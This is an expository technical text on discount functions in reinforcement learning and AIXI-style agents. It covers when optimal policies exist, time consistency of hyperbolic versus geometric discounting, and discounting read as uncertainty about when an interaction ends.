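If there are finitely many actions and percepts, any infinite list of deterministic policies has a limit policy, which policies in the list match for as many steps as we like. With two actions and two percepts, for example, there is one history before step 1, 4 before step 2 and 16 before step 3. A policy therefore makes 21 decisions in the first three steps, which allows $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, different ways to act. Because this number is finite for any number of steps, infinitely many policies in the list must agree on step 1. Infinitely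 many of these must also agree on step 2, and so on. The choices found this way define the limit policy.

Because the discount is summable, the limit of a sequence of policies whose values approach the optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ has exactly that value. By the truncation bound, a policy that agrees with the limit policy until step $m$ differs from it in value by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

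Hutter's waiting problem shows how the proof fails without a discount. In this environment, the agent earns a single reward of $(k-1)/k$ if it first takes action $b$ at step $k$. As $k$ grows, the policies "take $b$ at step $k$" converge to the policy that never takes $b$. Their undiscounted values approach 1, but the limit policy earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted rewards $0.9^k(k-1)/k$ fall to 0, which matches the value of the limit policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the same environment to warn that a well-defined goal can lack an optimal policy.

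### A computable discount

The proof does not use the assumption that a program can compute the discount. Leike needs that assumption to study how hard it is to compute optimal policies.

If the discount weights are not computable, even a trivial environment can have an optimal policy that no program can follow. Number all programs $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and let $\gamma_{2k-1} = 2^{-k}$. Set $\gamma_{2k}$ to twice $\gamma_{2k-1}$ if program $k$ eventually halts and to half of it otherwise. The weights sum to at most 3. At every odd step, let the agent choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 1 at the next step. The optimal choice at step $2k-1$ is to wait if program $k$ halts and to take the immediate reward otherwise. A program that followed this policy could be used to determine which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

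All the discounts in the table of horizons are computable if parameters such as $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are computable numbers. Like summability, computability restricts the designer's choice of discount and excludes no environment. If the designer picks a discount that is not summable, however, some restriction on the environment is needed.

### Discounts with an infinite sum

Lattimore and Hutter do not insist on summable weights. For hyperbolic discounting, or no discounting at all, they rely on a condition that they call Assumption 7. It requires the expected discounted reward still to come to vanish with time. For weights fixed at the start, this means

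$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The sum is not normalised, because $\Gamma_t$ is infinite for these discounts. If the weights are summable, the condition holds in every environment, since the expectation is at most $\Gamma_t$. Otherwise, rewards have to shrink over time, at a rate that depends on the discount. The table gives the total discounted reward for three reward sequences. The hyperbolic weights are those of an agent at step 1 with $\kappa = 1$.

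| Reward at step $t$ | No discount ($\gamma_t = 1$) | Hyperbolic ($\gamma_t = 1/t$) | Quadratic ($\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| $1/t$ | infinite | ≈ 1.64 | ≈ 0.64 |
| $1/t^2$ | ≈ 1.64 | ≈ 1.20 | ≈ 0.56 |

The quadratic agent can face all three reward sequences, but the hyperbolic agent needs rewards that fall, and the undiscounted agent needs rewards that fall even faster. Assumption 7 still requires either the weights or the rewards to shrink, but it allows falling rewards to make up for weights that don't shrink enough.

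As stated, the assumption is too weak to guarantee an optimal policy. In the undiscounted waiting problem, every policy receives at most one reward, so for each policy the reward still to come is eventually zero. Assumption 7 therefore holds, yet no policy is best. The gap is in the continuity step of the proof, which compares an endless list of policies and so needs the remaining reward to vanish for all of them at a common rate:

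$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\, \sup_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k\right] = 0.$$

The waiting problem fails this stronger condition because an agent that has waited until step $t$ can still earn almost 1, however large $t$ is. The proof works under the stronger condition. Summable discounts always satisfy the condition because the bound $\Gamma_t$ is the same for every policy, so the theorem holds in the case where most later work uses it.

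The hyperbolic weights in the table also satisfy the stronger condition in the waiting problem. With these weights, taking $b$ at step $k$ is worth $(k-1)/k^2$, which is largest at $k = 2$, so there is a best plan as judged from step 1.

Lattimore and Hutter warn that without Assumption 7 even $\varepsilon$-optimal policies need not exist. This can happen even when each deterministic policy satisfies the assumption on its own. Suppose the agent may press a button once, and pressing it after $n$ steps brings a reward of 1 on each of the next $n$ steps and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, the policy of pressing after $n$ steps earns a total of $n$. Every such total is finite, but they have no upper limit, so none of these policies is $\varepsilon$-optimal.

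A designer who wants hyperbolic discounting in all environments can make it summable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the weights to a power $\beta$ slightly above 1. A reward $d$ steps away then has weight $1/(1+\kappa d)^\beta$, and the agent's behaviour stays much the same.

### Environments with a bounded total reward

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses no discount. It defines an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition rather than a different one for every $\gamma$, so they looked for a way to avoid choosing a time preference.

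Two agents illustrate the problem. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps, the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer overtakes it at around step 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 steps. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

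Their solution is to admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. They call these environments reward-summable. The value of a policy is then just its expected total reward:

$$V^\pi_\nu = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r_k\right] \le 1.$$

The environment now determines when rewards are worth most. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. In step $k$, resting at the bottom gives a reward of $2^{-k}/16$, climbing gives none, and sliding down, which always follows a climb, gives $2^{-k}$. Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent with a geometric discount of $\gamma = 1/2$ would make the same choices if the rewards were constant, at 1/16 for resting and 1 for sliding.

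Any discounted problem can be written as a reward-summable one if the environment gives $\gamma_t r_t/\Gamma_1$ in place of $r_t$. But reward-summable environments also allow preferences that no single discount can match. One environment may give its whole unit of reward for a correct answer at step 3, and another may give it for a correct answer at step 10,000, with both answers counting fully. Under the quadratic discount, a reward at step 10,000 has a weight of only about one hundred-millionth. Lattimore and Hutter consider the approach elegant because it allows far more complex preferences over time than a discount does.

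They also point out a drawback of omitting the discount. The designer loses an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is, and has to change the rewards in every environment to make the agent more patient.

A larger drawback is that the class excludes environments that give steady reward forever. A reward of 0.01 per step adds up to more than the limit after 100 steps. A slot machine with a fixed payout rate is therefore not reward-summable, and neither is any MDP in which the agent can keep earning the same reward. The class also excludes the game that Legg and Hutter use to introduce their framework, in which the player repeatedly guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Including such a game requires deciding how fast its payouts shrink, which is equivalent to choosing a discount. The online post *Modifying Universal Intelligence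 Measure* describes the bound on total reward as a way of discounting the future.

Legg and Hutter anticipate the objection that there is no reason to expect the universe to satisfy such a bound. They reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that this interpretation should be made by a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent. The bound would then apply to the goal system, not the universe. This makes the restriction more plausible, but whoever builds the goal system still has to choose the time preference. Legg and Hutter mention geometric and harmonic discounting as simple ways to bound the total reward.

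A bounded total reward also does not ensure that an optimal policy exists. The undiscounted waiting problem is reward-summable, since its total reward never exceeds 1, yet it has no optimal policy. Legg and Hutter describe AIXI as the agent that attains the maximum of their intelligence measure, but bounding the total reward guarantees only that the measure has a least upper bound. Proving that some agent attains it requires a further argument. The existence proof would apply if every environment had to keep the reward at step $t$ below a common limit $c_t$, with the limits summing to a finite number, but the sequence $c_t$ would then effectively be a discount function.

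Later work has largely gone back to explicit discounts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes Legg and Hutter's measure in terms of discounted rewards across all computable environments, and Leike's general definition of value also includes a discount.

### From rewards to utilities

A more recent generalisation replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function on histories. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described agents whose utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each finite history. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to any continuous utility function on whole histories, including infinite ones, so percepts need not contain a reward. One motivation is AI alignment, where a designer may want to specify the agent's goal directly instead of sending it rewards.

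A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of a history fixes its utility to any desired accuracy. Continuity replaces the requirement of a summable discount, and the existence proof still works because policies that agree for a long time produce similar utilities. Discounted sums are continuous because events after step $m$ can change them by at most $\Gamma_m$. The utility in the undiscounted waiting problem is not continuous, because it could still end up at 0 or almost 1 however long the agent has waited.

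Wyeth and Hutter keep the assumption that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Under this assumption, a continuous utility function is always bounded, and for every $\varepsilon$ there is a single step $m$ after which nothing can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the history. An agent with a continuous utility function therefore has something like an effective horizon, even if its designer never chose a discount.

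Any continuous utility on infinite histories can be written as a discounted sum of rewards, apart from a constant. Scale the utility to lie between 0 and 1, and for each $k$ let $m_k$ be a step after which it can change by at most $2^{-k}$. The lowest utility a history can still end with never falls as the history continues. At each step $m_k$, give the agent a discounted reward equal to the rise in this minimum since the last such step. These discounted rewards add up to the final utility, apart from the constant. The one at step $m_k$ is at most $2^{-(k-1)}$, so it equals a reward between 0 and 1 times a weight of $2^{-(k-1)}$. The weights are therefore $1, 1/2, 1/4, \dots$ at the steps $m_k$ and 0 elsewhere.

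For example, an agent might have utility $1/T$ if it first reaches its goal at step $T$, and 0 if it never does. This definition contains no discount, but under the quadratic discount, a reward of 1 at every step from $T$ onwards has a discounted sum of exactly $\Gamma_T = 1/T$. The advantage of Wyeth and Hutter's formulation is therefore that the designer can state a goal directly, without first finding suitable rewards and weights.

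If a program can approximate the utility and the environment's probabilities from below, a program can also still approximate the optimal value from below, though it may never be able to bound its error. In environments that may stop, this holds if a history that ends early is assigned the utility of its worst possible continuation. For ordinary discounted rewards, this rule gives the usual value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

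Continuity excludes goals that depend only on what happens in the infinite long run. For example, an agent might have utility 1 if it presses a button infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No finite initial part of a history rules out either value. Continuity also excludes the long-run average reward, because the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect it.

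## When a discounting agent keeps to its own plans

A policy is optimal for a particular set of weights, so an agent that weighs rewards differently as time passes may not follow the plan it makes today. Lattimore and Hutter cite an example from psychology in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather take $100 at once than wait a day for $110.

Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a payment $d$ days away by $1/(1+\kappa d)$, produces this reversal. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the later payment is worth 15.3 on day 0 and the earlier one 14.3. On day 25 both are worth 50. After that the earlier payment is worth more, and by day 30 it is worth 100 and the later one 91.7. Under geometric discounting the later payment is worth $1.1\gamma$ times the earlier one on every day, so the preference never reverses.

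### One weight vector for each age

Lattimore and Hutter cover both cases by giving the agent a separate vector of weights for each age. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$, where $k$ is an index, not a power. At step $k$ the agent chooses the policy that maximises the expected sum of $d^k_t r_t$ over all steps $t \ge k$. A discount function $\gamma_t$ fixed in advance is the special case $d^k_t = \gamma_t$, with the same vector at every age. A sliding discount has $d^k_t = f(t-k)$, so the weight depends only on the delay.

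An agent is time consistent if, in every environment and after every history, its weight vectors up to that point all recommend the same action (apart from ties). Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when each later vector is a multiple of the first on the steps still to come:

$$\text{for every } k \text{ there is an } \alpha_k > 0 \text{ with } d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \text{ for all } t \ge k.$$

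One direction is immediate, since multiplying all weights by the same $\alpha_k$ leaves the best policy unchanged, just as dividing by the normaliser does.

For the converse, suppose the vectors are not proportional. Then the weights of some two future steps have one ratio in the first vector and a different ratio in a later one. For example, the earlier step might count twice as much as the later step at first, but only 1.5 times as much once the agent reaches step $k$. Suppose the environment offers a choice at step $k$ between a reward of 0.4 at the earlier step and 0.7 at the later one. At step 1 the agent plans to take the 0.4, because $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ is more than 0.7. At step $k$ it takes the 0.7, because $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ is less than 0.7. Whenever two weight ratios differ, we can choose rewards whose ratio falls between them, and the agent will change its plan. A consistent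 agent must therefore keep all ratios the same.

An agent meets the definition of consistency only if it keeps to its plans in every environment. An agent whose discount weights don't guarantee this may still keep to its plans in a particular environment. In Lamont and colleagues' experiment with three discounts, the hyperbolic agent kept to its plans at ten of the eleven values of $\kappa$ they tried.

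### Sliding discounts and the agent's clock

The theorem gives a short proof of a result that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955: geometric discounting is the only sliding discount that is time consistent. If the discount is consistent, then $d^2_t = \alpha_2 d^1_t$ for $t \ge 2$. If it is also sliding, this becomes $f(t-2) = \alpha_2 f(t-1)$. Each weight is therefore $1/\alpha_2$ times the one before it, so $f(n) = f(0)\,\gamma^n$ with $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$. (The case $\gamma = 1$, no discounting at all, also passes, but its weights have an infinite sum.)

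| Discount | Weight at step $k$ of a reward at step $t$ | Sliding | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma^{t-k}$ | yes | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | no | yes |
| Power, by absolute age | $t^{-\beta}$ | no | yes |
| Power, restarted at every step | $(t-k+1)^{-\beta}$ | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | yes | no |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next $H$ steps, then 0 | yes | no |

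Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, state the same result in continuous time. They write $D(s,t)$ for the discount applied at time $s$ to a reward at time $t$, with $D(s,s) = 1$, and require

$$D(s,t) = D(s,u)\,D(u,t) \quad \text{for } s \le u \le t.$$

For positive weights, this condition is equivalent to consistency. The Bellman equation depends on the condition because it computes today's value from tomorrow's. Hyperbolic discounting with $\kappa = 1$ violates the condition. A reward two steps away has weight 1/3, but multiplying the weights for two successive one-step delays gives $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. If a discount satisfies the condition but is not sliding, the Bellman equation still works, as Ko and Huh note, but the best action depends on the time as well as the state.

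An agent that uses power discounting by absolute age keeps to its earlier plans, even though its effective horizon grows and it becomes more patient as it ages. The weight of a reward at step 100 is the same whatever the agent's current age, so at step 1 the agent already compares rewards at steps 100 and 101 the way it will when it reaches step 100.

This consistency depends on a fixed starting point for the agent's step counter. Suppose an agent with the quadratic discount $1/(t(t+1))$ will have to choose between a reward of 0.8 at step 100 and a reward of 1 at step 101. The two weights are 1/10,100 and 1/10,302, so it plans to wait for the larger reward, and at step 100 it does. If someone resets its counter to 1 just before the choice, the weights become 1/2 and 1/6, and it takes the 0.8. Two quadratic agents started at different times can also disagree about the same choice, even though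 each keeps to its own plans. Resetting a geometric agent's counter changes none of its choices.

### A reward postponed for ever

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can go up or right at every step. Going right gives no reward. Going up at step $t$ gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$ and ends the opportunity, so the agent can get 1/2 at step 1, or 2/3 at step 2, or 3/4 at step 3, and so on.

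An agent with a constant horizon of two steps gives equal weight to the present reward and the next one and ignores the rest. At step 1 it compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, so it goes right and plans to go up next. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at step 3, so it goes right again instead of going up. It repeats this at every step and never earns any reward.

A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ stops. Going up after $n$ steps of waiting has the following value at step 1, if the first step has weight 1:

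| Steps of waiting | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 0.679 |

The agent waits three steps and collects 0.8 at step 4, which is worth 0.686 after discounting. At that step it still prefers to stop, because waiting one more step would be worth only $0.95 \times 5/6 \approx 0.79$.

A longer horizon doesn't help the constant-horizon agent. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it always plans to go up at the end of its window, but the window moves forward at every step, so it never does. An agent with a horizon of one step would at least take the reward of 1/2. The longer-horizon agent fails because it weighs all steps in the window equally. A two-step agent that gave the second step a weight of 0.95 would collect at step 4, just like the geometric agent.

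Programs that play games such as chess often search to a fixed depth, which is a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency still seems rare in these programs, presumably because most strategic games don't have rewards that grow in this way.

### Small inconsistencies

Exact consistency is a lot to ask of a real program, which rounds its weights and cuts off its planning at some depth. Lattimore and Hutter therefore bound the damage. They measure the distance between two weight vectors by adding up their differences over the steps that both cover:

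$$\Delta_{k,j} = \sum_{i \ge \max(k,j)} \left| d^k_i - d^j_i \right|.$$

They then compare an agent that follows its current weights at every step with one that sticks to the best plan from step 1. Judged by the weights at step 1 (and without a normaliser), the first agent loses at most

$$\varepsilon + \Delta_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1},$$

where $t$ is the first step from which the original plan expects at most $\varepsilon$ of further discounted reward. If the weights barely change from step to step, the loss is small in every environment.

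Before applying the bound, one should put the vectors on a common scale, since multiplying a later vector by a constant changes the distances but not the agent's behaviour. For example, a planner might use a geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.95$ and cut it off after 90 steps. On a common scale, each step only adds one new weight at the far end of the window. These weights start at $0.95^{90} \approx 0.01$ and shrink, adding up to less than 0.2. The term $\Delta_{1,t}$ is also below 0.2, so the agent loses less than 0.4 out of a possible total of nearly 20, or about 2%. For the two-step agent above, the bound is larger than the total reward available, so it puts no useful limit on the loss.

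Small differences between discount vectors can still add up to a large loss. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which any two vectors differ by only $\delta$, yet the loss is close to $\delta$ times the number of steps. Their agent gives no weight to the present reward and equal weight to each later step before a deadline. It could collect a reward of almost 1 at every step, but it always expects slightly better rewards if it starts one step later, so it keeps putting off the start and collects only a single reward.

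### Agents that know their weights will change

An agent may know that its weights will change and plan accordingly. *Me, myself and I* (2020), a paper on control problems with such preferences, distinguishes three types of agent. A pre-committed agent makes a plan and sticks to it whatever it later prefers. A naive agent replans at every step without expecting to replan again. A sophisticated agent foresees its later revisions and chooses only plans it will carry out.

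An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how much the difference can matter. At step 1 the agent weighs the first three rewards by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weighs the second and third by 3 and 1. It can go down at once for the rewards 4, 0, 0, which are worth 8 at step 1. If it goes right instead, it can choose at step 2 between ending with 1, 3, 0, worth 5 at step 1, and 1, 1, 3, worth 9. (Dividing all rewards by 4 would bring them into the usual range.)

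The naive agent goes right, hoping for 9. At step 2, under its new weights, the remaining rewards are worth 9 for the first ending and 6 for the second, so it takes the first, which was worth only 5 at step 1. The sophisticated agent predicts this and goes down for 8. An agent that could commit to a plan in advance would get 9, so at step 1 it would be worth giving up as much as 1 unit of value to be able to commit.

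Lattimore and Hutter model the sophisticated agent as a game with one player per time step, each with its own weight vector. The solution is a subgame-perfect policy, under which no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. If there is a last step, one can find such a policy by working backwards from it.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who can quit at some cost before a fixed date of death, or smoke on and die painfully. Suppose that the cost of quitting grows by 60% a year, that the painful death costs as much as quitting would cost at that date, and that the smoker discounts hyperbolically with $\kappa = 1$ per year. Relative to quitting today, quitting next year costs $1.6/2 = 0.8$, in two years about 0.85, and in three years about 1.02. A naive smoker plans every year to quit next year and never does.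 A sophisticated smoker works backwards from the date of death. One or two years before it, the smoker would not quit, because the discounted cost of the painful death is lower than the cost of quitting immediately. Three years before, the smoker would quit, because the painful death would cost 1.02 times as much. The same reasoning applies again with that year as the end point, so a sophisticated smoker quits within two years, however far off death is.

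If there is no last step, there may be several subgame-perfect policies. The two-step agent in the postponement example has exactly two. Under the first, it goes up at every odd step and right at every even step, and under the second it does the reverse. Under the first policy, it takes a reward of 1/2 at step 1, because it expects to go right at step 2, so waiting would bring no reward within its window. Under the second, it waits once and takes 2/3. Either way it gets more than the naive agent, which gets nothing.

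Lattimore and Hutter prove that every environment has at least one subgame-perfect policy when the weights are summable. Their proof sets all rewards after step $n$ to zero, solves the resulting finite game, and takes a limit as $n$ grows. But the agent must know all its future weights exactly, different solutions can have different values, and it isn't clear how the players would all choose the same one. They see these problems as another reason to use a consistent discount from the start.

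### Consistency and stationarity

Economists often justify geometric discounting by stationarity, an axiom that Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1960. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two dated payments, judged at a single moment, depends only on the amounts and the delay between them, not on how far away both are. Stationarity is easy to confuse with time consistency. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robots, derives geometric discounting from what it calls time-consistency, but the condition it states is stationarity.

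Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates stationarity from consistency by adding a third property, time invariance, under which preferences depend only on delays, not on the calendar date. He proves that any two of the three imply the third. For weight vectors, stationarity requires each vector to be geometric, time invariance requires the discount to be sliding, and consistency requires the vectors to be proportional. Strotz's result is the case in which time invariance and consistency imply stationarity.

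Each property can also hold without the others. Hyperbolic discounting satisfies only time invariance, and power discounting by absolute age satisfies only time consistency. If a designer raises $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 halfway through an agent's life, the agent has stationary preferences at every moment, but it breaks its plans when $\gamma$ changes.

This also affects how to read the choice between 100 and 110 dollars. Asking people today about both the near and the distant pair tests stationarity, but testing consistency requires asking them again after 30 days. Halevy ran both tests with first-year students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between payments a week apart and chose again four weeks later. More than half of the 117 students in the main experiment were time consistent, but only three quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent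 students did have stationary preferences, so a special preference for immediate rewards can't explain their changes of mind. Halevy suggests that some of them may have unexpectedly needed cash.

Designers have more reason to want time consistency than stationarity. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences and that stationarity has none. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that a group that gives weight to several members' preferences can't have stationary preferences, but can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance. Suppose two members discount with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the group averages their weights. If it fixes the average at step 0, the group keeps to its plans, and the patient member accounts for 95% of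 the weight by step 5. If it goes back to equal shares at every step, its discount is sliding but not geometric, so the group doesn't keep to its plans.

### Training with consistent and inconsistent weights

The same choice arises when a deep learning agent uses hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic weights are a mixture of many geometric ones, and uncertainty about a constant risk of termination produces the same mixture. Fedus and colleagues used this in 2019 to train an agent that learns a value for each of several geometric discounts. The agent combines these values in the same proportions at every step, so it in effect restarts its hyperbolic discount each time it acts.

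Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, correct this by measuring time from the start of the episode. If the discount is $d_t = \sum_i w_i \gamma_i^t$, the share of the $i$-th component at step $t$ becomes

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i \gamma_i^t}{d_t},$$

which moves weight towards the most patient components as the episode goes on. The best action now depends on the time, so the network receives the step count as an input.

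Their method also covers attitudes to risk. The agent learns the whole distribution of its discounted reward instead of only the mean, and it keeps a running total of the discounted reward so far, so it can judge the whole episode's outcome from any point in it. In a small grid with six targets, each of the six combinations of three levels of risk aversion and two discounts had a different best target.

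In a simulated investment problem, the agent can spend its wealth on an early goal or on a later one worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the risk-neutral agent reached the early goal in 43.8% of runs with hyperbolic discounting and in 27.5% with $\gamma = 0.99$. Moghimi and colleagues conclude that geometric discounting fails to capture preference reversals. But only two reward dates matter here, so a geometric agent with $\gamma \approx 0.976$ would give the two goals the same relative weights as the hyperbolic agent. Both would give the late goal about 0.70 times the weight of the early one, compared with 0.86 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper's consistent agent also would not reproduce the reversal between 100 and 110 dollars, because it would plan to wait for the 110 and would still wait on day 30.

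The main comparison uses 50 Atari games, with 10 million training steps and three runs per game. All agents in the table except the two geometric ones use a hyperbolic discount built from ten geometric components.

| Consistent agent compared with | Games in which it scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, as in Fedus and colleagues | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed shares, with the step count as input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
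| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten geometric values, acting on the most patient | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The mean improvement over the agent with fixed shares was 39.9%, and it fell to 15.7% when that agent also received the step count, so knowing the time seems to account for much of the advantage. Moghimi and colleagues attribute the rest to consistency.

The remainder may also come from patience. Scores in these games are undiscounted, and the consistent agent becomes more far-sighted as a game goes on, while the agent with fixed shares does not. The last row of the table partly addresses this, since the consistent agent also beats one that is as patient as possible throughout. However, that agent did not receive the step count. Testing an agent with both the step count and the most patient discount would separate the two explanations, but the experiments don't include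 one.

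## Discounting as a belief about when the interaction ends

An agent may care equally about rewards at every step but doubt that it will survive to receive the later ones. Under certain assumptions, it makes the same choices as an agent that weights each step's reward by the probability of surviving until then. Uncertainty about when an episode ends produces hyperbolic weights, and the other discounts have a similar explanation.

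### A constant risk of stopping

Suppose that after every step the environment stops with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever has happened so far, and that the agent wants to maximise its total reward without discounting. Let $T$ be the last step before the stop. To reach step $t$, the agent has to survive $t-1$ risks, so $P(T \ge t) = \gamma^{t-1}$. Let $r_t$ be the reward that the environment gives at step $t$ if it is still running. The agent receives $r_t$ exactly when $T \ge t$, and this event is independent of the agent's actions and percepts. The expected total is therefore

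$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(T \ge t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

Up to a factor of $1/\gamma$, the right-hand side is the geometrically discounted sum of rewards in an environment that never stops. This factor is the same for every policy, so both problems have the same best policies.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent lasts 100 steps on average and has a 37% chance of lasting longer than that. An agent that has reached step $k$ survives until step $t$ with probability $\gamma^{t-k}$, so its chance of surviving a given number of further steps is the same at every age. This is why the effective horizon is constant under geometric discounting.

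### Lifetimes of any distribution

The proof also works when the risk varies from step to step. For any distribution of the lifetime $T$ that the agent cannot influence, the reward at step $t$ has weight $P(T \ge t)$. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) uses this result for tasks such as serving visitors to an online platform, where visit lengths vary but follow a predictable distribution.

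Conversely, if a discount's weights never increase and shrink to zero, dividing them all by the first gives the survival probabilities of a lifetime. A discount that gives no weight to a ten-step warm-up does not describe a lifetime, because the probability of reaching step 11 cannot exceed the probability of reaching step 10. The survival probabilities sum to the mean lifetime, so a summable discount corresponds to a lifetime with a finite mean. Mandal and colleagues exclude the weights $1/(1+h)$ because an agent with these survival probabilities has an infinite expected lifetime, even though it is certain to stop eventually.

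Under this interpretation, Hutter's quasi-horizon $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ is the expected number of steps left, counting the present one, for an agent that has reached step $t$. The normalised value is the total reward the agent expects to receive before the interaction ends, divided by this number.

| Discount | Chance of stopping after step $t$ | At $t = 100$ | Expected steps left | At $t = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
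| Finite lifetime ($m = 20{,}000$) | 0 before step $m$, then 1 | 0 | $m-t+1$ | 19,901 |
| Geometric ($\gamma = 0.95$) | $1-\gamma$ | 5% | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 20 |
| Subgeometric | $\approx 1/(2\sqrt t)$ | ≈ 5% | $\approx 2\sqrt t$ | ≈ 20 |
| Quadratic | $2/(t+2)$ | ≈ 2% | $t+1$ | 101 |
| Power ($\beta = 1.5$) | $\approx \beta/t$ | ≈ 1.5% | $\approx t/(\beta-1)$ | ≈ 200 |
| Near-harmonic | $\approx 1/t$ | ≈ 1.4% | $\approx t\ln t$ | ≈ 460 |

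The quadratic discount is very pessimistic as a belief held at step 1. It implies a two-thirds chance of stopping after the first step, a mean lifetime of two steps and a chance of about 1 in 5,000 of reaching step 100. An agent that reaches step 100 expects 101 more steps, counting the present one. Few designers would hold the step-1 belief about a robot they had just switched on, but they could make it less pessimistic by starting the step counter at 100 instead of 1.

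Mandal and colleagues base a learning algorithm on the survival interpretation. It plans backwards from a step distant enough that little discount weight lies beyond it, and at each step it multiplies the later value by the probability of surviving one more step, $\gamma_{h+1}/\gamma_h$. They warn that planning for the average episode length fails if a few episodes are very long. Under the quadratic discount, for example, an agent that planned this way would only ever look two steps ahead.

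They also claim that a learner's regret, its loss compared with a benchmark policy, is never larger with uncertain episode lengths than under the matching discount. This is true if the benchmark policy has to choose without knowing the episode's length, as the learner does. But the paper defines the benchmark as the best policy for each episode's actual length, and regret can then be larger. Suppose an episode lasts one or two steps with equal probability, and the agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 1 and a reward of 1 at step 2. Under the matching discount, the options are worth 0.6 and 0.5, so a learner that always takes 0.6 has no regret. With uncertain lengths, the paper's benchmark earns 0.6 in short episodes and 1 in long ones, or 0.8 on average, so the same learner has a regret of 0.2 per episode.

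### When the equivalence fails

The proof holds only if the risk doesn't depend on the state or the agent's actions. Suppose a robot can earn 0.5 per step with a 1% risk of breaking down after each step, or 0.6 per step with a 2% risk. Its expected total is 50 with the first option and 30 with the second. If the designer uses $\gamma = 0.99$ for both, the robot prefers the second. The same problem arises on an online platform if visitors leave sooner when the recommendations are bad.

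The equivalence also assumes that nothing of value happens after the end. A fixed reward at the end would not change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected total. But if the reward depends on what the agent has done, the discounted sum leaves out something that can change which policy is best. For example, a person may save money for heirs, and a recommender system may be designed to bring a visitor back tomorrow.

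The discount should not include a risk that the environment model already accounts for. If the model includes a 1% risk of breakdown per step and the designer also sets $\gamma = 0.99$ to represent that risk, each step multiplies the weight on future rewards by $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$. The robot then plans as if it expected about 50 steps instead of 100.

### An unknown risk and hyperbolic weights

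So far the agent has known its risk of stopping. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting follows if the risk is constant but unknown. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a more general version of the derivation. Time is continuous here and starts at 0. With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the agent survives until time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. If its prior over $\lambda$ is an exponential distribution with mean $\kappa$, its overall probability of surviving until $t$ is

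$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{1}{\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}.$$

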